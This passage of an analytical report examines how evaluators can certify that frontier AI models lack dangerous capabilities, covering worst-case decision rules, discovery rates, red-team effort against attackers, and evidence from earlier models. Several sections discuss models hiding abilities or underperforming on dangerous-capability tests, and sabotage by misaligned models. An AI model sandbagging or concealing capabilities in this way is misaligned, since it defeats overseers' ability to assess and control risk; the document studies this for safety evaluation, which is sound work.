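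Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help graduate students who had laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. On two other SecureBio tests, the agent began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, instead of searching and running code at length, and scored lower than o3. Low scores like these are weak evidence of inability, because the way the agent worked had apparently changed.

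The same card shows that OpenAI did not treat headroom alone as a reason for precaution. In cybersecurity, the agent performed about as well as o3 and fell below the High threshold. OpenAI warned that these results were probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially, but it did not apply the High classification. Its precaution in biology also rested on a series of models approaching the threshold. An evaluator who judged by the worst case would have treated both subjects alike.

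An OpenAI staff member defended the biological decision to Fortune (2025), saying that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though he could not say for sure that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI repeated this reasoning almost word for word in its GPT-5 system card. In March 2026, the company applied its High cybersecurity safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

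### How the wording changed in 2026

On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Instead of relying on those assessments alone, Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk, although its policy required one only for models that had crossed the threshold.

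Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) replaced the policy with version 3.0 and described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but passing them was not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

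Version 3.4, in force since July, recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" for safety once a model passes a threshold. For sabotage by a misaligned model, the threshold is reached when such sabotage becomes plausible. At first, a simple argument from the model's limited capabilities may be enough. As the risk "becomes harder to rule out", Anthropic expects the argument to draw on monitoring, restrictions on what the model can access and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive. When capability tests stop being convincing, the developer has to find other evidence, but doesn't automatically have to reject the model.

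Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations regardless of what its rivals do. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all relevant competitors have strong protections and its own fall short. Otherwise it says it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its regular risk reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, whereas a demand to rule danger out does not allow benefits to be weighed against risks.

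Anthropic's later judgments about biology follow the same pattern. In June, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later explained that it had launched Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, with almost all biology queries blocked. For people who wanted help with biology, this was close to not releasing the model, though everyone else could use it. Anthropic narrowed the block after the launch.

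In assessing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, this time "with some uncertainty". The company kept the same biological safeguards on the general-access version and allowed only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1. In an outside review, MCNAIR pointed out that the assessment depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. Such evaluations may be more informative than quick tests, but they are harder to repeat for every new model.

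Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) explicitly grades its claims by likelihood. It considers it "unlikely" that models have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities they could use without anyone noticing, and "very unlikely" that severe misalignment pervades a model's behaviour unnoticed. Among its limitations, it lists the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. The report treats this possibility as a reason for less confidence in an overall judgment, whereas under a worst-case rule it could decide the matter by itself.

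A developer can also conclude that it has crossed a threshold before any test shows it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing from five days later, in which Anthropic had determined that it met its threshold for accelerating AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, says the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

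This precaution is based on a forecast and doesn't require testers to determine what a particular model is hiding. The response is also limited. For a highly capable model, Anthropic's policy requires external review if the public risk report omits important information, but it requires delay only in the competitive situations already described.

### A release that Anthropic did hold back

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. His reason, quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), was that the classifiers meant to block misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its controls.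 Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, also writes that the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

Anthropic attributed the pause to inadequate safeguards, not to testers' failure to rule out a hidden capability. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withheld a model in any of these cases solely because testers had failed to rule one out. Both companies avoided a degenerate rule by acting on signs that a threshold was near and by choosing remedies they could adjust. Their decisions don't refute the degeneracy argument, because neither company tried to certify a model while treating every pessimistic hypothesis as still possible.

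The pause can end because Anthropic can improve its classifiers and measure how often attackers get past them. Amodei said the pause could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic therefore decides how good the classifiers must be, and a failed attempt to break them can't prove that no attack exists.

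## Limiting the set of hypotheses or the claim being certified

The degeneracy argument depends on an ambiguity set without credible limits, so the most direct fix is to set limits. An evaluator can cap the prior probability that the model is dangerous at p̄ and set a floor on the discovery rate λ. After any period of testing without a discovery, the probability of danger is higher for a higher prior and for a lower λ. The worst member of the set therefore always combines the cap with the floor, and putting both into the earlier formula gives the testing time that brings every member within tolerance. The table gives the days needed for a tolerance of 1% and the lowest floor that would let an evaluator certify within 100 days.

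| Cap on the prior | λ at least 0.1 | λ at least 0.01 | λ at least 0.001 | Floor needed for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46 | 460 | 4,595 | 0.046 |
| 0.9 | 68 | 679 | 6,792 | 0.068 |
| 0.99 | 92 | 919 | 9,190 | 0.092 |
| 0.999 | 115 | 1,150 | 11,502 | 0.115 |

Raising the cap from 50% to 99% doubles the testing time, and so does halving the floor. If an evaluator can't decide between those two caps, the testing time is uncertain by six weeks, but if the choice is between floors of 0.1 and 0.001, testing could take six weeks or more than twelve years.

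Very low rates occur in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused errors only once every 5,000 years of running time. If a dangerous capability were that hard to find, an evaluator with a cap of 50% would need about 23,000 years of testing.

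The floor also has to hold for the whole period of testing. With a cap of 50%, the daily discovery rates must add up to about 4.6 before the worst case falls to 1%. Suppose λ starts at 0.1 but halves every 30 days as the testers run out of ideas. The sum then levels off at about 4.3, so the worst case stays above 1.3% however long they continue.

If testing has a cost, it is worthwhile under maximin only when the floor on λ is high enough. With the earlier costs and a cap of 50%, the floor had to be about 0.06. Only the ratio of the daily cost to λ matters here, so if a day of testing cost a tenth as much, a floor of about 0.006 would be enough.

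### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Engineers faced a similar problem with software for aircraft and nuclear plants. A "failure" there is the harmful event, so it corresponds to a model succeeding at a dangerous task. In another 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, the first failure would take over a million years to appear with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

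Littlewood and Strigini considered someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate. After seeing it run for t hours without failing, that person should expect an even chance of another t hours without failure, so an even chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of observation. A shorter test would be enough only if the person started with strong beliefs about the failure rate, which Littlewood and Strigini thought engineers could rarely justify for complex software.

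Peter Bishop, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which uses only the prior beliefs an assessor can defend. An assessor can seldom defend a complete probability distribution for a failure rate, but may be able to defend one or two statements about it, such as 80% confidence that it is below one in a thousand. Among all the priors that fit those statements, CBI uses the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion after testing. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes CBI as a special case of maximin with two options, accept and reject. Because the assessor's beliefs limit the ambiguity set, test results can change its decision.

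Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, work through an example. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. A company sets out to build self-driving cars that are 100 times safer, and before any road testing it is 90% confident that it has succeeded. It wants to show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers.

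The worst prior that fits this belief has only two points. It puts 90% of the probability on cars that meet the company's goal exactly, with nothing to spare, and 10% on cars that are very slightly worse than human drivers. Slightly worse cars are the hardest bad cars to detect. If θ is the company's prior confidence, r the human fatality rate and g the goal, the number of fatality-free miles needed is approximately

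n = ln[19 · (1 − θ)/θ] / (r − g)

where 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence. With θ = 0.9, the company needs 69 million miles. With θ = 0.1, it needs 476 million. A standard calculation without prior beliefs, from a study by the RAND Corporation, gives 275 million.

This is the stopping formula with r − g in place of λ. The company did not have to defend a lower bound on the discovery rate, because the claim implied one. Any car that violates the claim causes fatal accidents at a rate above r, and road testing exposes it to much the same conditions as ordinary use. An AI model's danger depends on what attackers can elicit, but λ depends on what testers can elicit, so the claim implies no lower bound on λ unless the evaluator can connect the two.

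No number of fatality-free miles would support a claim that the cars are safer than the company's own goal, because the company's stated beliefs leave open the possibility that no car is safer than that.

CBI does not test whether the 90% was justified. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting from the historical record of similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what fraction turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. For someone who begins with no opinion, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance that the next project succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n projects. Eight successes in a row would justify 90% confidence, and 98 would justify 99%. But they warn that engineers have no convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. AI developers would need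 a record of comparable models whose hidden capabilities had eventually been discovered.

Testing takes much longer when the assessor states fewer beliefs. Salako and Muhammad consider an assessor who wants to be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 tasks correctly. With a complete prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 tasks without a failure are enough. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates, the worst case requires about 39,000 to 47,000 such tasks, depending on where the ranges begin and end. For some choices of range, no amount of later success is enough after a single failure.

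### Certifying a success rate

An evaluator can also certify a narrower claim. The certificate could state that a model rarely succeeds at a given set of tasks, with given tools and a given token budget, rather than that it lacks a capability.

If the model's success rate in that setting is q, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − q)^n. For q = 0.1%, this falls to 5% after about 2,995 trials, a figure that *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives for software that reads financial documents. An evaluator who sees no success in 2,995 independent trials can therefore put the rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. For a limit of 1%, 299 trials are enough. The 95% means that the procedure would wrongly pass a model at or above the limit at most one time in 20, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the limit.

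An unbroken run of failures also does not show that the rate is zero. By the calculation in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 22% chance of passing the 299-trial test. Passing is the correct result, since the model's 0.5% success rate is below the limit, but a rate below the limit can still be dangerous. At a rate of 0.1%, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that users often send orders of magnitude more queries than testers do.

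*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, formalizes this test. The evaluator sets a threshold for the success rate and tries to reject the hypothesis that the model's rate is at or above it. The paper gives exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential test, which the evaluator can stop early. After each trial, a sequential test of this kind compares the probability of the results at the threshold with their probability at some lower rate. It ends when the results are sufficiently more probable at one rate than at the other. If the model lacks the capability, the sequential test takes up to 40% fewer trials on average.

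Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing several capabilities, since each test adds another chance of a false pass. The simplest correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With ten capabilities and a joint error of 5%, each test may err only 0.5% of the time, so a limit of 0.1% requires about 5,300 failures per capability instead of 2,995. They applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited conclusions that a capability was absent had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

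Kaur (2026), a researcher at the security company APIsec, examines how far additional trials can help in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper compares the hypothesis that the harm rate is at some level with the hypothesis that it is half that level. If the higher rate is 1%, 458 harmless results in a row raise the odds of the lower rate tenfold. But if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 harmless results can't double the odds. Kaur's audit of eight evaluation suites found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

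Better elicitation can achieve what more weak trials can't. Suppose a red-teaming campaign gets harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one campaign that gets no harmful output is as informative as roughly 4,400 prompts from a benchmark with a harm rate of 0.1%. In the stopping model, such a campaign would raise λ, but the evaluator still needs evidence for the 90% figure.

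AISI's optstop tool saves trials by stopping when the measured success rate is precise enough or its precision has stopped improving. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch (2026) tested it on nine combinations of score type and performance level, most with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each. The tool would have saved 57% to 97% of the planned attempts, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

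A rule based on precision can stop sampling too early when successes are rare, because a long run of failures produces a very precise estimate. If optstop used a flat prior instead of its more elaborate model, about 80 failures in a row would narrow the estimate to within five percentage points, and sampling would stop before a capability that works once in 200 attempts had much chance of appearing. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the uncertainty as five times larger than it is, which would require more than 400 failures under the flat prior. None of the runs that produced the reported savings triggered this safeguard, since their lowest success rate was about 5%, and Pilditch tested it separately.

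All these methods assume that trials are independent, or at least that their order doesn't matter. If a model fails every trial because nobody gave it the right tool, 3,000 failures provide little more evidence than one. Kaur makes the same point about hidden ability, arguing that failures provide almost no evidence about whether a model could produce a harmful output under some other form of elicitation. The certificate is sound only for the setup the evaluator tested, and attackers can use a different one.

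### Matching testers to attackers

To make a claim about attackers, the evaluator has to compare the attackers' search with the testers'. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes using a red team as a stand-in for potential attackers. If the model and the way people use it stay fixed, the comparison depends on whether the red team has more labour and skill than the attackers. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model.

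This comparison can remove the need for a floor under λ. Suppose testers search for t days without success, attackers then search for the equivalent of T days, and both would find the capability at the same unknown rate λ. The probability that the model is dangerous and the attackers succeed is

p̄·e^(−λt)·(1 − e^(−λT)) / (p̄·e^(−λt) + 1 − p̄)

If λ is high, the testers would probably have found the capability already. If λ is very low, the attackers probably won't find it either. The worst case lies in between, at a capability that testers would take roughly as long to find as they actually spent. With a cap of 50% on the prior and no restriction on λ, the highest possible value is:

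| Testers' effort compared with attackers' | Worst-case probability that attackers succeed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 17% |
| 3 times | 8% |
| 10 times | 2.6% |
| 27 times | 1% |

The upper probability that the model has the capability is still 50%, but the upper probability of harm falls as testing continues. Tests that fail to elicit the capability can therefore now justify a certificate, even under maximin. The certificate covers only attackers up to a stated level of effort, not everything the model could do in principle.

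The cap on the prior matters more here than it did with a fixed floor. If the cap is 90% instead of 50%, testers need about 109 times the attackers' effort to bring the worst case down to 1%. The evaluator also has to assume a limit on how much better the attackers are at searching. If attackers find capabilities ten times as fast, ten days of their work count as 100. If nothing limits their advantage, the worst case returns to 50%.

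For misuse, evaluators can make that limit more credible by having better access to the model than attackers do. *Declare and Justify* suggests letting evaluators fine-tune a version of the model without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Outsiders can check some of this, including the red team's size, budget and tools. If the weights were stolen, attackers could fine-tune the model too, and evaluators would lose this advantage.

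The comparison doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own. *Declare and Justify* finds it unclear how anyone could justify assuming that testers have fully elicited such a model's capabilities.

Redwood Research discusses a partial answer, in which developers train a model to hide an ability, for instance by performing well only when a prompt contains a password, and then check whether elicitation recovers it. This gives direct evidence of how well elicitation works, which failing to find an ability in the real model can't provide. If testers found the hidden ability within ten days in each of five such exercises, and λ were the same in all of them, they could conclude with 95% confidence that λ was above about 0.08.

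That result is much less certain to apply to the real model. Developers designed the practice models to underperform, and a model that learned to underperform in training might resist elicitation in other ways. Developers can also run the exercise only with abilities they already know how to observe. Redwood Research thinks a few varied examples would do much to address the worry that the hiding is artificial, but it offers no remedy for the restriction to observable abilities.

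### Why such certificates expire

A certificate that depends on attackers' effort gets weaker as their effort becomes more productive. Suppose testers put in 27 times the attackers' effort, which lowers the worst case to 1%. If better tools then make the attackers ten times as productive, the ratio falls to 2.7 and the worst case rises to about 8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

Falling computing costs have the same effect on a token budget. A certificate might cover ten times as many tokens as an attacker can currently afford. That margin lasts about 3.3 years if the price of tokens halves every year, and one year if it falls tenfold every year. The loss of margin matters most where larger budgets keep improving results, as they did in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

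The amount of extra testing needed for a larger attack budget depends partly on how much progress attackers lose when an attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a four-stage task in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. Testers run an agent ten times from the beginning of each stage, and it fails every time. They want to show with 97.5% confidence that an attack has at most a 1% chance of completing all four stages. If every failure sends the agent back to the start of the task, the test results support this claim for attacks of up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support the claim for attacks of only up to ten attempts.

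When success is rare, the number of failed trials testers need for this task grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts attackers can make if failures erase all progress, and in direct proportion if they erase none. If cheaper computing lets attackers make 16 times as many attempts, testers need about twice as many failed trials in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. Agents that can save files and notes between sessions are probably closer to the second case. The calculation also assumes that an agent starting from a prepared stage is at least as likely to succeed as one that reaches that stage during a real attack, and the tests don't check this.

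Evaluators can leave a margin or test again. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin because later advances in scaffolding are hard to rule out. AISI likewise advises placing less confidence in an argument from inability as a model's results approach the level considered dangerous. Redwood Research suggests repeating the evaluation as tools improve and treating conditions as fixed between evaluations.

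Repeating the certification helps only if the developer can still act on the result. A developer that keeps a model on its own secure servers can add safeguards or withdraw access when a certificate expires. Once it has published the weights, it can't recall them, so the certificate would have to cover every later improvement from the start. No red team can substitute for what Redwood Research calls "the entirety of the ML research community".

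### Reporting how wrong the estimate can be

An evaluator could report how low λ would have to be to change the decision, instead of defending one floor. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for decisions with very little information, takes this approach. The method needs a model of the system, a description of the uncertainty and a required level of performance, according to *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (2011). The uncertainty takes the form of nested sets that widen around a best estimate. *Decision making under uncertainty in energy systems* (2019) defines a decision's robustness as the greatest uncertainty at which it is still sure to meet the requirement.

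Suppose the best estimate of λ is 0.1, the prior probability of danger is at most 50%, and certification requires reducing it to 1%. After 46 days of failed testing, certification meets this requirement only if the estimate is right or too low. After 100 days, it meets the requirement even if the true rate is 2.2 times lower than the estimate. That factor rises to about 8 after a year and about 79 after ten years. Each further day of failed testing increases the overestimate that certification can tolerate, so the tests affect the result even though λ has no agreed floor.

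The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich argues that info-gap theory is a form of maximin, not an alternative to it, and that it covers only possibilities near an estimate that may be badly wrong when uncertainty is severe. *Robust detection of exotic infectious diseases in animal herds* (2011) supports the first point by proving that, under mild conditions, the info-gap choice is the same as the worst-case choice at a given level of uncertainty.

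His second point is more damaging for capability testing. If the true λ is 0.0001, the estimate is 1,000 times too high, and being safe against an eightfold error gives no protection. An evaluator who started with an estimate of 0.01 would need more than a year of failed testing even if that estimate were exactly right. Robustness measures how far the estimate is from the point where the decision changes, not how likely the true value is to lie beyond that point.

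The number is still worth publishing, as long as it isn't presented as a measure of safety. With a prior of at most 50%, a year of failed tests establishes that certification holds if λ is above 0.0126. A regulator who thinks λ could be 0.005 can see that those tests aren't enough.

### Does the limit decide the answer?

One objection to all these repairs is that the verdict now depends on the evaluator's assumptions, not on the tests. A developer with 60 days before a launch could assume that λ is at least 0.077, just high enough to certify at a cap of 50%. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that the partial beliefs used in CBI strongly influence its conclusions.

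The tests do contribute something. If the developer's assumption is correct, 60 days of searching would expose a dangerous model about 99% of the time, and a discovery would lead to refusal regardless of that assumption. Without a floor, maximin gave the same verdict before and after the search. But the assurance from the tests is limited by the evaluator's confidence in the floor. To lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to 1% after a search that finds nothing, the evaluator must put the chance that elicitation could never reveal the capability in a dangerous model at no more than about 1%. Starting from 90%, that chance must be no more than about 0.1%.

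That standard is hard to meet with practice exercises that contain hidden abilities. To show with 95% confidence that elicitation misses fewer than 1% of these abilities, testers would need 299 exercises in a row without a miss, and the exercises would have to be representative of the real model. The objection is therefore strongest where evaluators choose λ by judgment, and weaker where they can compare their effort with that of human attackers.

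Evaluators can at least make it harder to choose a limit to get a particular verdict, either by fixing the limit before testing begins or by having someone other than the developer set it. *Declare and Justify* goes further and proposes that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and submit the justifications to outside experts, with development halted if the experts find them inadequate. A developer who couldn't defend a floor would then have to stop even if no test had found anything, which is the same result that maximin gives with no floor.

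## Estimating the hidden gap from earlier models

A developer who can't defend a limit on hidden capability by judgment might find one by looking at earlier models. Researchers have often returned to a released model with better tools, more tokens or further training, and measured how much more it could do. If the gains were always small, the new model probably has little hidden capability too. This argument treats the earlier models as a reference class, a group of similar cases used to predict the next one.

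### What the record proves on its own

Suppose that evaluators tested n earlier models by a standard procedure, and that later work revealed all of each model's headroom. A new model has just been through the same procedure. The evaluator assumes only that the n + 1 gaps are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the newest model is as likely as any other to have the largest gap. At most one gap can be larger than all the others, so the n + 1 equal probabilities add up to at most 1:

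P(new gap is larger than every earlier gap) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

Nineteen earlier models therefore support a 5% statement, 99 support a 1% statement, and a 0.1% statement needs 999.

The bound requires no prior probability of danger and no discovery rate. Suppose the new model can complete tasks that take a skilled human three hours, danger starts at ten hours, and the largest of 19 earlier gaps was four hours. The model is dangerous only if its gap is at least seven hours, which is larger than any earlier gap, so the upper probability of danger is 5%. With the losses used earlier, maximin certifies when that probability is below 1/11, so 11 earlier models would be enough. If the new model had instead completed seven-hour tasks, a gap of three hours would make it dangerous, and the 5% bound would not apply because three hours is less than the largest earlier gap.

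The 5% is an average over all the records an evaluator might have collected. If the 19 earlier models happened to have unusually small gaps, the true chance that a new model has a larger one is above 5%, and the evaluator cannot tell this from the record. The bound also covers only one new model. If evaluators apply a record of n earlier models to k new ones, the chance that at least one new model has a gap larger than any in the record can be as high as k/(n + k), which is 50% when n and k are both 19.

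### Beyond the largest gap on record

In the example, danger required a gap of seven hours, and the record was four. Exchangeability alone doesn't make that threshold safer than one just above four hours. Gaps could vary so much that the largest of any 20 is nearly always more than ten times the next largest. The new gap would then have almost a 5% chance of being more than ten times the record.

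To get a lower figure, the evaluator has to assume a shape for the tail of the distribution, which describes how quickly larger gaps become rarer. The table compares two shapes. Both treat M, the largest of the 19 earlier gaps, as a size that 5% of models exceed. With an exponential tail, the chance of exceeding a given size is multiplied by 0.05 each time that size increases by M. With the power-law tail used here, the chance halves each time the size doubles.

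| Size of the new gap | Exchangeability alone | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than M | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| More than 2M | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| More than 5M | 5% | 0.00003% | 1% |
| More than 10M | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | 0.5% |

If M is four hours, the gap that only one model in 1,000 exceeds is about 9 hours with the exponential tail and 200 hours with the power law. Nineteen models are too few to tell which tail is right. The probability that 100 more models would all have gaps below 2M is 78% under the exponential tail and 8% under the power law, so even that result would favour the exponential but hardly prove it.

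A theory of how tests work could supply the shape instead. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangers on a single scale of severity. The most severe danger a model is capable of is y, and the most severe one that testers detect is ŷ. Tests for anything above y always fail. Below it, r(u) is the rate at which tests detect danger at severity u. The probability that testers detect nothing above a level x is then

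F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

This is the earlier formula e^(−λt) with severity in place of time. If r is a constant k, the shortfall y − ŷ has an exponential tail and averages about 1/k.

The answer changes if the tests are less sensitive to severe dangers. In one example, severity runs from 0 to 10 and the danger threshold is 5. A test suite with constant sensitivity has just under a 10% chance of never detecting that models have crossed the threshold. If its sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, the chance rises to 40%. If the threshold is above the point where sensitivity drops, the chance is more than 80%, even for a suite four times as sensitive below that point. Sensitivity may well drop in practice, because models may have incentives to underperform on tests for the most dangerous abilities. Bova and colleagues accept that measuring F accurately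 will usually be difficult, so the exponential tail remains an assumption about the tests.

### What later work found in earlier models

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on techniques such as web browsing, better prompts and choosing the best of many answers. It expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which developers would have to increase training compute to get the same score without the technique. Most gains were above 5, and some were above 20.

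Many of these figures are only lower limits. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so Toolformer's gain was equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute, but the comparison doesn't show how much more. The largest gains were in the thousands. Fine-tuning a model on human instructions and preferences was equivalent to more than a 3,900-fold increase for following instructions, but it gave no gain on many other language benchmarks.

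A few gains hundreds of times larger than the typical one suggest a power law. But if the evaluator measures gains in factors of ten, a gain of 3,900 is only about five times as large as a gain of 5, so the tail looks much lighter. The evaluator would have to know which scale tracks the danger. The figures also describe techniques, not models, and researchers mostly publish techniques that work, so the evaluator can't put the figures directly into the 1/(n + 1) formula. Eli and Joel's *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* is an early attempt to extend such figures into the future, and it warns that it contains a lot of guesswork.

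METR (2024) studied the same question on particular models, using 195 fairly easy tasks for AI agents. OpenAI's training after the initial stage raised GPT-4's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. The gap was therefore much larger for someone testing the raw model than for someone testing the finished one. METR thought its choice of tasks might have exaggerated the gains. But it could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, few of the tasks were dangerous, and it expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

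Some later retests found almost no hidden capability. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared the developers' own coding scaffolds with METR's general ones. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code did better than METR's scaffold with Opus 4.5 in 50.7% of samples, and Codex did better with GPT-5 in only 14.5%. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

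Other studies found large gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, the best scaffold beat the worst by 6 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 28 for Claude Opus 4.7, after excluding attempts spoiled by a software fault. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. Starace also cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which better elicitation raised Claude Sonnet 3.5's score on a software benchmark from 33% to 62.2%.

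The studies by METR, Starace, and McFadyen and colleagues cover 19 different models in total, the number needed for a 5% statement. But they used different tasks and different kinds of elicitation, so their gaps can't be treated as a single record. The largest group tested with a single procedure is the ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks. Ten models support a bound of 1/11, at which certifying and refusing are equally good under the losses used earlier. All ten models were still improving when they ran out of tokens.

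### Gaps that are still open

The bound applies to each earlier model's true gap, but researchers know only the part they have found so far. Suppose 5% of models have true gaps above eight hours, and later work typically finds half of each gap, so the largest gap on record is four hours. The chance that the new model's true gap is above four hours is then 22% with an exponential tail and 10% with the power law, rather than 5%. The error is larger with the exponential tail because it puts more models between four and eight hours.

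An evaluator could avoid this problem by making a narrower prediction. If each earlier model had a year of follow-up work, the evaluator can treat the gains found in a year as exchangeable and set an upper limit on the gains a similar year of work would find in the new model. This would help a developer who plans to test again after a year. The prediction does not cover the second year, or attackers who try harder than earlier researchers did.

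### Predicting expensive runs from cheap ones

Measuring even one gap can be expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that one 100-million-token attempt at a simulated network attack costs $3,000 with GPT-5.5 and $5,000 with Claude Mythos. The linear relationship between average success and the logarithm of the token budget seems to offer a way to forecast the results of such runs from cheaper ones.

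*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examines the individual tasks behind that line. Successful attempts at the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The success rate on a task therefore stays near zero until the token budget approaches that number, then climbs quickly along an S-shaped curve, which the paper approximates with a random-walk model. Because the climb starts at different budgets for different tasks, averaging over many tasks can produce a smooth line.

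If the discovery rate λ were constant, a 90% chance of success would take about 22 times the token budget of a 10% chance, so runs with small budgets would produce some early successes. If the chance of success rises more steeply with budget, those runs give much less warning. When a task takes about 20 million tokens, λ is close to zero for the first few million, and a hundred failures at one million tokens are almost no evidence of what would happen at 20 million.

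A few short runs can still show how strong a model is overall. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each cut off at one million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation gives each model five attempts at 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt, for a maximum of nearly 27 billion tokens, more than 1,000 times as many as the short runs use. But they also found it hard to predict which new tasks each model would be able to solve, and an evaluator worried about one dangerous task needs that prediction.

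Other forecasting work has run into the same difficulty. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, asked language models to predict the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Showing them related runs cut the error by 39% on loss curves, which track how well a model is learning, so a reference class helps when the quantity is smooth. But none of the methods reliably spotted in advance which runs would fail. For research agents working on a task, a forecast from a single run was no better than assuming the score would stay the same, though reading several runs together helped rank tasks by how much improvement was still to come.

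The slope of an early curve is also a poor guide. The agents in Liu and colleagues' experiments improved more slowly at large budgets, so a forecast from their early progress would be too high. Four sizes of Qwen3.5 model showed the same general pattern, which suggests that related models may at least indicate the shape of the curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* predicts accuracy across a model family better by also modelling how much hints help each model. However, only one of the five families it uses was designed as a series with a single data recipe, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining error comes from the method and how much from the families.

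### Choosing the class

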